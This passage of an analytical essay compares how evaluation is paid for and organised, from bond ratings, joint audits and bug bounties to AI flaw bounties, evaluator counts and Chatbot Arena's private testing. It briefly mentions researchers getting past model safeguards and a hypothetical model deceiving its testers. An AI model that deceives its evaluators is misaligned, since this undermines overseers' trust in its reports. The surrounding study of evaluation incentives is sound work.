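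White offers three other explanations. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 shocked investors, which may have made issuers more willing to pay to prove that they were sound. A federal rule of 1936 had also barred banks from holding bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative, and the agencies may have realised only in the 1970s that issuers needed good ratings to sell their bonds to banks and would pay to get them. Finally, ratings are useful to both investors and issuers, so an agency can charge either side, and the agencies may have been slow to notice this.

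In a 2002 article for the magazine Regulation, White wrote that cheap photocopying was probably the major cause of the switch to charging issuers, but his later paper lists it as one of four possible causes. Photocopying would explain why investors became worse customers, while the other explanations suggest that issuers became better ones, and all four could have been true at once. Sales records might help to separate them, since sales of manuals should have been falling if copying was already a serious problem. Without such evidence, the switch is consistent with free-riding but doesn't prove that it happened.

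After the switch, the agencies published their ratings for anyone to use for free. The agencies also grew. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history of the period, cites a finding that Moody's never had more than four employees between 1920 and 1935, and the economic historian Richard Sylla's statement that the agencies had only a "handful" of analysts before they charged issuers. By 1995, S&P had 800 and Moody's had 560. The bond market and the rules that required ratings were growing too, so issuers' fees probably don't explain the whole increase. But the fees seem to have paid for more evaluation, and the agencies no longer had to hide the results from people who hadn't paid.

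### Ratings after the switch

Because the two switches came four years apart, researchers could measure how payment affects ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the ratings Moody's and S&P gave to the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

| Period | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | S&P's ratings compared with Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
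| 1971 to mid-1974 | Issuers | Investors | Lower |
| Mid-1974 to 1978 | Issuers | Issuers | No different |

S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category, such as from A to AA, and the rest had stayed the same. As a result, issuers' interest rates fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points. That saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974, which implies a typical bond of around $51 million.

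S&P's ratings rose only where it had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect a higher fee or because the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues concluded that issuers gained bargaining power when they started paying. Their comparison with Moody's rules out a general change in the bond market as the cause. But Moody's was charging issuers throughout the period, so its ratings may have been too high as well. The results show that S&P's ratings rose to the level of Moody's, but not how accurate either agency's ratings were.

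*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the rise more favourably. Issuers may share more private information with an agency they have a contract with, so some of the higher ratings may have been deserved. The study found that companies tended to be more profitable later when agencies paid by issuers were more optimistic about them. After the switch, these agencies also became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors.

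Both interpretations could be partly right, since an agency could learn more about all its clients and still be too generous to the most valuable ones. A conflict of interest more easily explains why only some bonds benefited, but issuers that paid high fees may also have had more private information to share.

Regulation is another possible cause of generous ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, created a category of nationally recognised agencies and told securities firms to use only their ratings when calculating how much capital they needed. It worried that a bogus agency might sell AAA ratings to anyone who paid. The SEC immediately put Moody's, S&P and Fitch into the category. Over the next 25 years it admitted only four more agencies, all of which had disappeared through mergers by the end of 2000.

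*Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* compares companies given a rating before the SEC's action with companies given the same rating after it. Companies first rated Baa, the lowest of Moody's investment grades, were 19 percent more likely to fall to speculative grade if they were rated after the action. This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' findings, because the SEC's rule protected Moody's and S&P equally and so could have made both more generous without changing the gap between them.

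White thinks critics of the rating agencies overstate the importance of who pays. The agencies had charged issuers for more than three decades before their ratings of mortgage bonds failed disastrously in 2007 and 2008, and he puts more blame on the rules that forced banks and other institutions to rely on a few agencies. But the long delay doesn't prove that the payments were harmless, because Jiang and colleagues detected a small effect within four years of S&P's switch to charging issuers.

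AI evaluators face a similar choice between access and independence. A developer may show more to an evaluator it has under contract, which could make the evaluator's reports both more accurate and more lenient. Researchers could look for both effects in bond ratings because they could check many ratings against the same outcome, whether the bond defaulted. Reports on AI systems have no equivalent outcome, because a developer may replace a model before its flaws cause harm, and harm that does occur can be hard to trace to a flaw that an evaluator missed.

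Clients' bargaining power also differs. Rating agencies had many issuers as clients, so losing one would usually cost an agency little. Only a few developers build the most advanced AI systems, so an evaluator that loses one as a client loses much of its potential work. Payment could therefore affect AI evaluators more than the bond-rating effect, a fifth of a rating category, would suggest.

### Competition from agencies that investors pay

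A few agencies still charge investors. After one of them, Egan-Jones, began to cover companies that S&P already rated, S&P's ratings of those companies became more responsive to credit risk and its rating changes became more informative, according to *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014). Markets also reacted more strongly to those changes, according to a CFA Institute digest (2014) of the research.

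Xia contrasts this with earlier research in which S&P's ratings got worse after a competitor that also charged issuers entered the market, as the shopping models predicted. The effect of a new agency may therefore depend on whether it needs the issuer's approval, rather than on how many agencies there are. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when. If it tended to choose companies that investors had begun to watch closely, their attention might also have made S&P more careful.

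Issuers seem to respond as well. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers disclosed more bad news after Egan-Jones began to cover their companies, particularly where other agencies' ratings tended to be inflated. Coverage by S&P had no such effect. Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demand higher interest when an issuer-paid rating is more favourable than an investor-paid one. Some investors evidently consider who paid for a rating, at least when they have a second rating to compare.

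Ratings paid for by investors aren't necessarily better. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three agencies that charge issuers and found that neither way of paying makes ratings stricter or more accurate. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden downgrades of several steps. If Xia is right that Egan-Jones made S&P more careful, a direct comparison of the two understates what Egan-Jones contributes.

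Investors can also bias the ratings they pay for. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) finds that investors' preferences are likely to distort these ratings, although scrutiny from the company's wider group of investors can counteract this. For instance, investors who already own a bond may lose money if an agency downgrades it. Similarly, a donor who funds AI evaluators because they worry about AI might be more likely to renew a grant after an alarming finding than after a reassuring one.

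The larger problem with charging investors is the free-riding that Skreta and Veldkamp warned about. Cole and Cooley's *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (2023) finds that charging investors is efficient if the agency can overcome free-riding, but otherwise produces too little information. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models competition between agencies paid by investors and agencies paid by issuers. In the model, investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings, but free-riding is one reason they never dominate the market. Bongaerts concludes that society would be better off without them, because they duplicate existing information. Xia's results suggest that some of this duplication is useful, since it seems to improve the issuer-paid agency's work.

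Selling ratings to readers also affects which companies get rated. VoxEU's *Credit ratings and regulatory risk weights* notes that users tend not to buy information about new and small firms. An AI evaluator that depended on subscribers would probably also concentrate on the most popular models and rarely test obscure ones, even if some were dangerous.

The closest equivalent to Egan-Jones in AI may be a donor-funded evaluator that tests the same systems as evaluators paid by developers. If the bond market is a guide, it could improve the other evaluators' reports even if its own were no better. But Egan-Jones can rate an issuer's bonds without permission, whereas an evaluator needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. This competition would therefore work best for released models.

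### When two firms audit the same company

Another way to get a second opinion is a joint audit, in which two or more accounting firms audit one company and sign a single report. Oliver Marnet's *Joint Audit & quality*, published by the audit firm Mazars, which has an interest in the subject, reports that France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966. Denmark required them from 1930 to 2005, and about 50 other countries require them for some companies or industries.

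*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) presents a model in which a joint audit by one big firm and one small firm can produce less precise evidence than the big firm would alone, because each firm can leave some of the work to the other. This runs against the usual argument for joint audits, that two firms will gather better evidence than one.

The basic effort model gives a simplified version of this argument. Suppose that missing an error in the accounts costs the auditors 4 in damages, and a unit of effort costs a big firm 1. If the big firm is the only auditor, it pays all the damages, so it puts in 1.39 units of effort and misses the error 25 percent of the time. Now suppose that a small firm also signs the accounts and would pay a quarter of the damages, but needs twice as much time to do the same work. The big firm now risks only 3, so it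 stops after 1.10 units. The small firm risks 1 and a unit of effort costs it 2, so it does nothing. Adding the second auditor therefore raises the chance of a missed error from 25 to 33 percent.

The result depends on how the firms share the damages. If each firm lost as much from a missed error as a sole auditor would, for example because both firms' reputations suffered, the big firm would go back to 1.39 units. The small firm would still do nothing, so the second signature would add no protection.

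French data can't easily show whether joint audits work, because every listed French company has one. Researchers can compare different pairs of audit firms there, or compare France with other countries, but countries differ in other ways too. Denmark is more useful because it required joint audits for listed companies for 75 years and then dropped the rule.

*Consequences of the abandonment of mandatory joint audit* (2017) examines Danish companies after the requirement ended. Those that had joint audits paid higher fees, though the difference shrank over time, and the study found no improvement in quality that could explain it. This is what we might expect if auditors were relying on each other, but the cost of coordinating two firms could produce the same result. Companies could also choose whether to keep two auditors after 2005, so if more complicated companies tended to keep them, that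 complexity would account for part of the higher fees.

In *Who's Watching?*, Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander also note that studies of past audits haven't found that joint audits are of higher quality. Marnet is less convinced by these studies because they rely on disputed measures of quality. Outsiders rarely learn how good an audit was, so researchers often look for indirect signs, such as accounting estimates that make profits look unusually healthy. An audit could be better without changing these signs much.

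After Denmark made joint audits voluntary, the four largest accounting firms' share of the work rose in the companies studied. Requiring two auditors may therefore keep smaller firms in business, even if it costs more and doesn't improve the audits. That would matter more in AI, where there are few evaluators and a developer might otherwise hire the same one every time. A new evaluator could also learn from an experienced partner, provided it did some of the work, unlike the small firm in the worked example.

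AI evaluators have more to gain than accountants from working in pairs, because two accounting firms check the same accounts against the same rules, while two AI evaluators can use different methods. Suppose each evaluator working alone would miss a flaw 25 percent of the time. If their methods are completely independent, each could let its miss rate rise to 50 percent before the pair did as badly as one evaluator with the original 25 percent rate. The more their methods overlap, the less their miss rates can rise before the pair loses its advantage.

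Accounting firms that sign a joint audit report share responsibility for it, and readers can't tell which firm did what. AI evaluators usually publish under their own names and don't have the same legal liability for what they miss, so credit for a finding probably matters more to them than the risk of paying damages. Separate reports on the same system would preserve that credit. They would also show a funder which evaluator found nothing, as long as both had the same access and looked for the same problems.

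### How bug bounties reward the first finder

Whereas joint audits divide responsibility for a missed error, bug bounties give the whole reward for a flaw to one person, usually the first to report it. According to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), the browser company Netscape pioneered them in 1995, and Google, Intel, Facebook and Microsoft now run their own. A bounty rewards the finder for information that would otherwise benefit mainly the company and its customers. Running a bounty programme also signals that the company takes security seriously.

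The drawback is that several people may do the same work but only one will be paid. Suppose looking for a flaw takes $500 worth of a researcher's time, and each researcher has a 50 percent chance of finding it. Researchers join the search as long as they expect to earn at least $500.

| Bounty | Researchers who join | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Total cost of their time | Average number of duplicate reports |
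|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 3 | 88% | $1,500 | 0.6 |
| $3,000 | 5 | 97% | $2,500 | 1.5 |
| $5,000 | 9 | 99.8% | $4,500 | 3.5 |

Raising the bounty from $3,000 to $5,000 attracts four more researchers, who spend $2,000 worth of time to raise the chance of success by about 3 percentage points. The researchers lose this wasted time, while the company only has to read the duplicate reports, so it has little reason to limit how many people take part. Researchers actually differ in skill, and the contest model in *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* allows for this by letting people of different abilities decide whether the search is worth their effort.

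A programme also becomes less attractive to researchers as it gets older. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) found in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly, and that companies can hardly raise rewards fast enough to compensate. Programme managers want as many researchers as possible, which increases the competition. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws have not yet been found.

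With the same numbers as before, a researcher searching alone breaks even on a bounty of $1,000. If only difficult flaws are left and the chance of success drops to 5 percent, the break-even bounty rises to $10,000. An old programme that pays $5,000 is then a worse prospect for researchers than a new one that pays $2,000, even if the old one's flaws are more dangerous. The company could raise its reward for serious flaws, but it would have to know roughly how hard they are to find.

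Few people seem to earn a living from bug bounties. Black Duck, a software security company, cites an analysis by the consultancy Trail of Bits in which a small group of researchers earned most of the money. The top seven people in a Facebook dataset reported an average of 0.87 flaws a month each and earned an average of $34,255 a year, or about $3,300 per flaw. They may have earned more elsewhere, and many people hunt for bugs in their spare time. Still, an organisation that needs permanent staff and secure computers could not easily depend on bounties.

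It is also unclear how much security the money buys. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* describes the benefits as hard to quantify. Counting reports isn't enough, because a company's own staff might have found some of the flaws anyway.

Bug bounties have an important advantage over developer-pays evaluation, because the developer pays only when someone finds a flaw. The developer still has some influence, since it decides which flaws qualify and how much to pay for each, and it may restrict what the finder can publish.

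Bounties also suit some kinds of AI evaluation better than others. A researcher who gets past a model's safeguards can show that it happened, as can someone who breaks into a website. But an evaluator who measures how long a task a model can complete, or who searches carefully and finds nothing, has no flaw to claim. A bounty would not pay for those results, though developers may need them just as much. Frequent new models would keep attracting researchers, according to the pattern that Maillart and colleagues found, but probably to the easy flaws in each one.

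### Flaw bounties for AI systems

AI developers have some bounty programmes, but in March 2025 Longpre and Appel noted in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that developers often restricted the AI part of these programmes to security flaws. Someone might be paid for finding a way to steal customers' data but not for finding that a model gave dangerous mental health advice. Many developers offered only an email address for reporting flaws.

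Longpre and Appel were summarising a paper by 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security. The paper proposes "flaw bounties", which would also cover safety and trustworthiness. Developers would publish rules for testers, offer a safe harbour to anyone who followed them, and let people report flaws anonymously.

A standard report would describe the system and the flaw, explain how to reproduce it, and list the policies it violates. If the flaw is in what a model writes, the report should also say how often it occurs, because AI models can give different answers to the same prompt. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 2 percent of the time, a developer that tries it 100 times has about a 13 percent chance of seeing no harmful answer, and might wrongly reject the report.

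Duplicate reports are also harder to identify for AI models than for ordinary software. If one repair to a program fixes two reported problems, they were probably the same flaw. When two researchers get past a model's safeguards with different prompts, it may be unclear whether they found one weakness or two. Paying for every prompt may mean spending a lot on minor variations, but paying only for the first may discourage people from exploring how widespread the weakness is.

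Some flaws affect several developers' models at once. Longpre and Appel call these transferable flaws and say researchers often report them to only one developer. Transferable flaws are an example of the public-goods problem. Suppose a method for getting past safeguards works on five developers' models, and learning about it is worth $10,000 to each. If finding it takes $20,000 worth of a researcher's time on average, no developer would offer a large enough bounty alone, although learning about it is worth $50,000 to the five combined.

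If each developer paid $5,000 for its own copy of the report, the researcher would earn $25,000 and the search would be worthwhile. But this works only if the developers can't get the information from each other. Once one of them publishes the flaw, or a repair that reveals it, the other four have no reason to pay.

Longpre and Appel propose an AI Disclosure Coordination Center to get reports to everyone affected. It would send each report to the relevant developers, to companies that build products on their models, and to government agencies, then release it to the public after a delay. It could set longer delays for sensitive flaws to give developers time to repair them.

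Such a center would make each finding more useful, but it could weaken developers' incentive to pay for findings. A developer that expects to receive reports from its competitors' bounty programmes could offer smaller bounties, or none. To counter this, all the developers that receive a report could share the cost of the reward. In the example, a payment of $4,000 from each would just cover the researcher's time and leave every developer $6,000 better off. The center would then need to collect the money in advance or find a way to make developers pay after they had seen the report, and it would have to decide how much each flaw was worth to each developer.

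## Counts, surveys and leaderboard data on AI evaluation

Bond ratings, joint audits and bug bounties are only partial guides to AI evaluation, so data on what AI evaluators do would help. Researchers have counted published evaluations on some topics, examined who controlled a small number of projects, and analysed two million comparisons from a popular leaderboard. None of these studies set out to measure free-riding, and their results often have several possible explanations.

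### Who evaluates the social impact of AI

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, made the first large-scale count of evaluations of how AI models affect society. They collected the reports developers published when releasing 186 models, and 248 other sources that appeared after release, 211 of them written entirely by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about each of seven topics: 0 if it left out the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it.

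Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64, but the method exaggerates the gap. A developer that published nothing on a topic scored 0, while an outsider who ignored a topic isn't in the data, because the researchers found outside evaluations by searching for each topic. By the counts in the paper's appendix, developers averaged about 1.8 on the topics they did report. Outsiders still gave more detail, but much of the gap comes from topics on which developers reported nothing.

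| Topic | Share of the 186 release reports that mention it | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 8% | 0 |

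The last column counts each model separately, so a study that tested ten models counts ten times. Just over half of the outside evaluations are about sensitive content. None are about the people who label training data or moderate content, probably because only the developer knows how many it hired, where they work and what they do.

Outsiders also concentrate on well-known developers. They produced 242 evaluations of Google's models and one of a model from the Emirati company G42. Google had 15 models in the sample and G42 had one, so Google still received about 16 times as many evaluations per model. Reuel and colleagues may have missed some studies of obscure models, but they think the gap exists mainly because evaluators choose popular ones.

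The counts exclude reports by METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, which mostly deal with other subjects, such as biosecurity. They therefore don't show how thoroughly outsiders test for dangerous capabilities. They also measure how much detail a report gives, and a detailed report can still describe a poor test.

### Would free-riding show up in the counts?

If evaluators were free-riding, we would expect neglected topics, few repeat tests, and evaluators waiting for each other's results. But other problems can cause the same patterns, so we also need evidence that would differ between the explanations.

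| Explanation for a gap | What else we would expect |
|---|---|
| Free-riding | Evaluators with access and staff drop a planned test after someone else publishes a similar one |
| No access | Gaps shrink when developers publish their models and data |
| Legal risk | Outside testing increases after a developer adopts a safe harbour |
| Scarce staff | Evaluators turn down work that a funder would pay for |
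| Attention | Evaluators keep repeating tests that make news, while dull subjects stay empty |

Outsiders have neglected some topics but evaluated sensitive content many times, so there is no general shortage of repeat tests. The volunteer's dilemma predicts this mix of neglect and duplication, but so would differences in how much attention topics get or how easy they are to measure. The dataset gives only the year of each outside evaluation, so it can't show whether one evaluator waited for another to publish.

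Developers could also free-ride, by testing less where outsiders test more. But both groups cover sensitive content the most and labour the least. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and their answers suggest why. One said that sensitive content is easier to measure than most of the other topics, and another said that companies worry about toxic output because it could damage their reputation. Such factors could lead developers and outsiders to favour the same topics, which could hide some free-riding.

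Changes over time are a little more informative. Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Outsiders can't have replaced it, because they publish little on the subject and often lack basic facts, such as where a data centre is. Reporting on bias also declined. For instance, Meta published detailed bias evaluations with its early Llama models but only vague mentions with its most recent release in the sample. Free-riding is a more plausible explanation for this decline, since outsiders have studied bias extensively. But one interviewee said bias was something "we downplay" because of the political climate, and that developers tend to run evaluations only if these help sales or if regulation forces them to. People may not notice or admit that they rely on others' work, so interviews can't rule out free-riding either.

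The counts by developer are a rough test of the idea that evaluators study difficult topics when they can get the material. EleutherAI, a nonprofit, publishes both its models and its training data, and 17 of the 46 outside evaluations of its models were about privacy or environmental impact. For Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, the figure was 6 of 184. This fits the idea, but DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, and only 1 of the 66 outside evaluations of them was about either topic. Training data may matter more than the model itself, because an evaluator who has the data can check whether the model has memorised private information from it. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers three developers and EleutherAI's models also differ from the others in size and age.

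### Access and control in smaller projects

Counts of published work leave out people who would evaluate AI if they could. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They asked who decided what each project tested and how, and who controlled its computing, data, money and access to models.

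Africans led the design of eight projects but controlled the resources throughout the funding period in only two of them. Adan and colleagues rated only these two as highly independent. They acknowledge that this link is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their sample is also small and covers only projects with enough public documentation.

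All twelve projects depended on time-limited resources, such as research grants or free computing credits. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, used five short-term sources, each with its own application. None of the five projects that measured models' abilities documented any computing resources beyond the current project, which they would need to test new models as they are released. A count of missing follow-up tests can't distinguish teams that left the work to others from teams whose credits ran out.

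Computing wasn't always expensive. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 GPU hours for one study, which would cost about $40 at the price assumed earlier. A study of fetal ultrasound scans, led from Barcelona, ran on a single consumer-grade chip. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans but took no part in the design or analysis. Adan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority, which cheap computing alone wouldn't fix.

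An international network of government AI safety institutes ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools each time. Two of the network's ten members, Kenya and Canada, have no documented role in running models in any of the tests. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, while Canada translated material and analysed results in Cantonese and Farsi. Both would look like free-riders in a count of who ran models, though the tests needed their work. Canada's case suggests that a shortage of money isn't the only reason for the division of labour, but the published reports don't show whether either country chose its role.

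Relying on another institute's tools has a drawback. In the third test, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had Kiswahili speakers who could spot such errors, but the lead institute controlled the scoring. This doesn't prove that the arrangement caused the errors, but it shows why one shared evaluation may be worse than several separate ones, even when it saves money.

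Similar complaints go back several years and aren't confined to Africa. Adan and colleagues cite earlier surveys, including those by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini in 2022 and Birhane and co-authors in 2024. According to their summary, auditors lacked shared standards, tools and protections, and their work was fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced places. Both surveys came before the sharp rise in donations and investment in 2026, so they are more useful for understanding how the field began than for estimating its present size.

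### Legal risk and flaws that nobody reports

An evaluator with enough money and staff may still hold back out of fear. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe a model risk losing their access to it or receiving legal threats. A safe harbour, in which a developer promises to protect good-faith researchers from both, has to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because a developer that promised only not to sue could still close a researcher's account. The promise binds only the developer that makes it, and it doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model. It also protects researchers less if the developer alone decides who was acting in good faith.

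In the effort model, legal risk raises the cost of searching. Suppose a unit of effort costs 1 and also carries a 2 percent chance of a dispute that would cost the evaluator 50. The expected cost is then 2, so evaluators who each gain 4 from a finding stop when they have a 50 percent chance of making it, instead of 75 percent. A safe harbour that removed the legal risk would bring the chance back to 75 percent, but not to the 95 percent that five evaluators would choose together, because they would still be free-riding. More testing after a developer adopts a safe harbour would therefore show that legal risk had been a problem, but not that it had been the only one.

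Reuel and colleagues use "safe harbour" differently, to mean protection for developers that report problems with their own models in good faith. They recommend it because fear of legal trouble or a damaged reputation discourages disclosure. It could lead developers to publish more, as a safe harbour for testers could for outsiders.

Some flaws never enter any count because the person who found them told nobody or told only one company. Longpre and Appel point out that researchers often report a flaw to one developer when it affects several. The other developers can't free-ride on a finding they never receive, so they have to find the flaw themselves or leave it in place.

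Suppose the same flaw affects five developers' models, and each developer searches on its own and keeps the result private. With the usual values, each puts in 1.39 units of effort and has a 75 percent chance of finding the flaw. Together they spend 6.93 units, but if their searches are independent, all five find it only 24 percent of the time. A shared search of 3 units would find it 95 percent of the time and inform all of them. Secrecy prevents free-riding here, but the result is more expensive and worse. (The shared search still needs somebody to pay for it, which is where free-riding returns.)

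A researcher who finds a flaw in a model may have sensible reasons for telling only the company that made it. The researcher would have to test other models to learn whether they share the flaw, perhaps in breach of their developers' terms, and then find out how each company accepts reports. Nobody can count unreported flaws directly. A survey could ask testers which flaws they had kept to themselves and why, although those who fear legal action may not want to answer.

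### Do evaluators favour dramatic results?

Attention can also distort what evaluators choose to test. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that incentives favour alarming findings about what a model can do over findings about what it tends to do, because journalists, company founders and social media users take more notice of a scary new ability. For example, a headline that a model deceived its testers gets almost as much attention if the rate was 1 percent as if it was 50 percent, so evaluators gain little by measuring the rate carefully.

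Leicht adds that developers can gain from alarming results too, because a model that can plan a deception or help with a cyberattack sounds powerful. Developers can encourage such findings by deciding which evaluators get access and which results to feature in their own reports.

In the effort model, such an uneven finder's reward could lead evaluators to put too much effort into dramatic subjects while free-riding leaves the others neglected. More money wouldn't necessarily correct this, since evaluators could spend it on the same subjects.

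Leicht's essay argues from incentives and doesn't count evaluations by subject. Cost may explain part of the pattern he describes. An evaluator needs only one success to show that a model can do something, but needs about 1,500 runs to measure a 1 percent rate to within half a percentage point. Safety is also a good reason to begin with capabilities, since a model that can't carry out a cyberattack won't do so whatever its tendencies. Alarming behaviour makes news too, as alarming capability does. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which dealt with what agents had done and why, was widely reported.

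The counts by Reuel and colleagues are a weak test of Leicht's argument because they leave out most of the evaluations he has in mind. Their finding that outsiders concentrate on famous developers is consistent with his argument, but evaluators may also choose famous models because more people use them. A better test would sort one evaluator's projects by subject, cost and news coverage, including the projects it considered and dropped.

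Leicht also worries about donors, because some who fund prominent evaluators also fund policy groups that campaign for more evaluation, which makes it easy for opponents to allege self-interest. He doesn't claim that donors have corrupted any particular result. He proposes that evaluators become ordinary businesses without a political mission, and that government institutes and civil society groups hire them and decide what they test. This is close to pooled funding because the developer doesn't choose the evaluator.

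### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed evidence of developers' influence over published results comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, voters prefer a model to one rated 50 points lower about 57 percent of the time.

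Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let some developers test several unnamed versions of a model at once and publish only one score. Google tested ten versions between January and March 2025. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and its total rises to 43 if versions on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images are included. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

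As in Dave and colleagues' simulated market, the best of several scores is partly luck, but on the real site some versions may also be better than others. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the best of 20 will be about 1.87σ above the average. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and found that testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points, which implies that σ was about 27. (A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for only ten versions, which doesn't fit.)

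In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the simulation's spread of scores themselves, so the result reflected that choice rather than anything on the site. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note apparently by the operators, explains that they simulated identical submissions, so only luck could separate the scores.

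A rough calculation supports the operators' position on the effect of luck. A model's rating has a standard deviation of about 6 points after 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests. The table compares the expected gain from luck alone with the gain when σ is 27.

| Versions tested | Gain if the versions are identical | Gain if scores vary as in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 15 points |
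| 10 | 10 points | 41 points |
| 20 | 12 points | 50 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 54 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 60 points |

The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things. If σ is about 27 and luck accounts for only 6 points of it, nearly all of the 50-point gain comes from real differences in how much voters like the versions. Nobody outside Meta and the site knows how much Meta's 27 versions differed, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

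Singh and colleagues also tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of one model, which received 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models ranked between them. The operators replied, correctly, that this difference was within the margin of error. But a developer who is free to publish only the higher score still gains from the difference. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

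The operators argue that when a developer's versions really differ, finding the best one is part of a benchmark's job, and everyone gains if it is released. But the version that voters on this site prefer may not be the best for other uses. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from the site. The models' win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 percent with none of this data to 49.9 percent when it made up 70 percent of the training mix, with limited benefits on other tasks. The operators answered that this benchmark has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the results don't apply directly to the site.

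A developer can also release a different version of a model from the one it tested. Simon Willison (2025), a blogger, quoted a statement from the leaderboard's operators saying Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a model customised to optimise for human preference. The high score was accurate for that model, which the public couldn't download. The operators then added the downloadable version to the site.

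Unequal use of private testing matters even if every score is accurate. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues showed that a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one if the weaker family's developer tested several versions and the stronger family's developer submitted only one. The operators replied that their policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. They also said they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. Cohere competes on the site, and most of the paper's authors worked there, so both sides had an interest in the dispute.

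Willison was disappointed by the operators' first response because it didn't address the unpublished scores. If a developer tests 27 versions and publishes one result, readers don't see the other 26, which would have shown how its models usually perform. This resembles the shopping for credit ratings that Skreta and Veldkamp modelled, except that the developer doesn't need a second evaluator. Free-riding doesn't explain the missing scores, since the evaluations took place but the public couldn't see all the results.

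### Chatbot Arena's rules and income since the dispute

The site, now called Arena, has changed some of its rules. The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives the results for unreleased models to the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw a model |
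| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers can test several versions, with no stated number |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule |
| Show models to voters more often when their ratings are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and users' experience |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

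Arena now marks a model's score as preliminary if people voted on it before its release, and removes the label once the model has enough new votes. This deals with luck, because later voters don't know which version was lucky, but not with the unpublished versions or the advantage of testing more of them. A developer that offers early public access to a model must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released one is different. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, already contained both rules.

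Arena's funding has changed more than its rules. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and started selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. In January 2026 it announced a $150 million investment and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with (LMArena, 2026). By June its sales were running at about $100 million a year, according to The Next Web (2026), although customers pay for what they use and may not buy the same amount again. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

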